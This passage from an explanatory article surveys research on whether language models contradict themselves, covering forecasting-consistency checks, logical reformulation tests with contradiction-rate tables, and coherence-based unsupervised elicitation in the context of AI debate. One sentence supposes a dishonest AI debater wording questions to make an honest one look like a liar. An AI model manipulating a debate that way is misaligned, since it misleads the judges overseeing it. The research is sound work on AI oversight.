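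OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule about opposites on 58% of questions from prediction markets. The researchers who tested it also compared each model's consistency with its accuracy on events whose outcomes were known by then. On the prediction-market questions, the overall correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For a rule about conditional probabilities, it was 0.92. But for the rule about opposites, on questions from news articles, it was −0.36, so the models that broke this rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

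A test like this can identify good forecasters even if making forecasts more consistent doesn't make them more accurate. Consistency probably correlates with accuracy partly because more capable models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a consistency rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on the other rules.

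As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of their checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. It would fail others. For example, if the chance of rain on Saturday is 50%, and the chance of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday is also 50%, then the chance of rain on both days must be 25%, but the forecaster would still answer 50%.

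But a forecaster that treated each day's weather as a separate coin toss would also say 25% and pass that check. A forecaster that was 99% sure of rain every day in the Sahara would pass too, as long as it calculated its other forecasts from that assumption. The ten rules follow from the laws of probability, so any forecaster that obeys those laws passes all ten, even if it knows nothing about the weather.

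Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a model to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible for a language model that answers each question separately. Passing the checks is therefore an achievement, but the model's picture of the world could still be wrong.

### How often do current models contradict themselves?

Many models don't yet pass even simple tests. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and four new versions of each. One question asks whether cats are mammals, and a harder version asks whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. The right answer to both is yes.

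They ran the models in April 2026 and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly, so a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would count as inconsistent. Their figures still give a lower and an upper bound on how often the models contradicted themselves. A model that answers the original question correctly and gets another version wrong has contradicted itself, so the lowest possible rate of contradiction is the difference between the first two columns below. The highest possible rate is the share of questions on which the model failed at least one version.

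| Model | Right on the original question | Right on all five versions | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 38.6–39.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 10.6–14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3–13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with more reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 6.3–13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 8.2–13.1% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 1.7–3.1% |

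GPT-5.4-mini almost always answered the original question correctly, but it contradicted itself on nearly two in five questions. It had little trouble when Gu and Chen put a sentence into the passive voice, but it often failed when they added negations or reversed an "if" statement. People rarely phrase things in these harder ways, so the model probably contradicts itself less often in ordinary conversation. In a debate, though, a dishonest opponent could word its questions this way to make an honest debater look like a liar.

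More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with piled-up negations, but on questions about "all" and "some", the model began to answer "Cannot be determined". It did this on 119 of 250 questions and was wrong every time. A model that gave this answer to every question would never contradict itself, but its answers would be of little use.

Other studies look at different kinds of inconsistency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with their own answers when later asked to evaluate them, and found that agreement varied by model and by type of test. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models with extra training on a narrow task contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, which resembles cross-examination by copies.

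Inconsistency can still be a useful warning of error. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks. GPT-4o, an older model, was right more often, by 35.9 percentage points, on tasks that it approached in the same way each time. But inconsistency was only a moderately reliable sign of failure. Given one task that the model failed and one that it completed, picking the one it approached less consistently would identify the failure about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right slightly more often on yes-or-no comparisons than on questions with several steps (80.0% against 75.7%), even though its answers to the comparisons were less consistent (62.4% against 76.6%). There were only 21 comparisons, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

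### Choosing answers because they fit together

Coherence can do more than reveal mistakes if the model already knows something about the subject. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to train models without giving them any correct answers. Their method labels a large set of claims as true or false:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
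2. It picks another claim and asks the model which label is more likely, given the labels on the rest.
3. It removes simple contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true".
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set now scores better. Early on, it sometimes keeps a label that makes the score worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

The score rises when the model can predict each label from the others, and falls with each contradiction. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

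Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four consistent ways to label them. Two of these apply a single idea throughout, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other lying and cheating. Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two is correct. The method produces the first because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means.

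This worked well on three standard tasks. The table compares it with training on correct labels (or human opinions, for the last task) and with an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone.

| Task | Labels that fit together | Correct or human labels | Logical consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
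| Choosing the better of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues think the earlier method did worse because many features of a text that have nothing to do with truth can still satisfy simple logical rules. In their own method, the rules mainly prevent the model from giving every claim the same label. The rules were essential when the task was choosing between replies, but dropping them did only moderate harm when the task was recognizing misconceptions. Starting with eight wrong labels also lowered accuracy only moderately on the misconceptions task, because the method could correct them later.

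These results fit Lewis's condition that witnesses need some credibility of their own. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about several methods of this kind, among which it counts debate. It proves that these methods succeed when what the model has already learned closely approximates the process that produces the real data.

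Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method had to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model judged the poems by a standard unrelated to the sun and did no better than chance. Checking its labels for contradictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers knew the labels were wrong because they had chosen the right ones themselves, and they say that people would still have to check whether a model has interpreted an instruction as intended.
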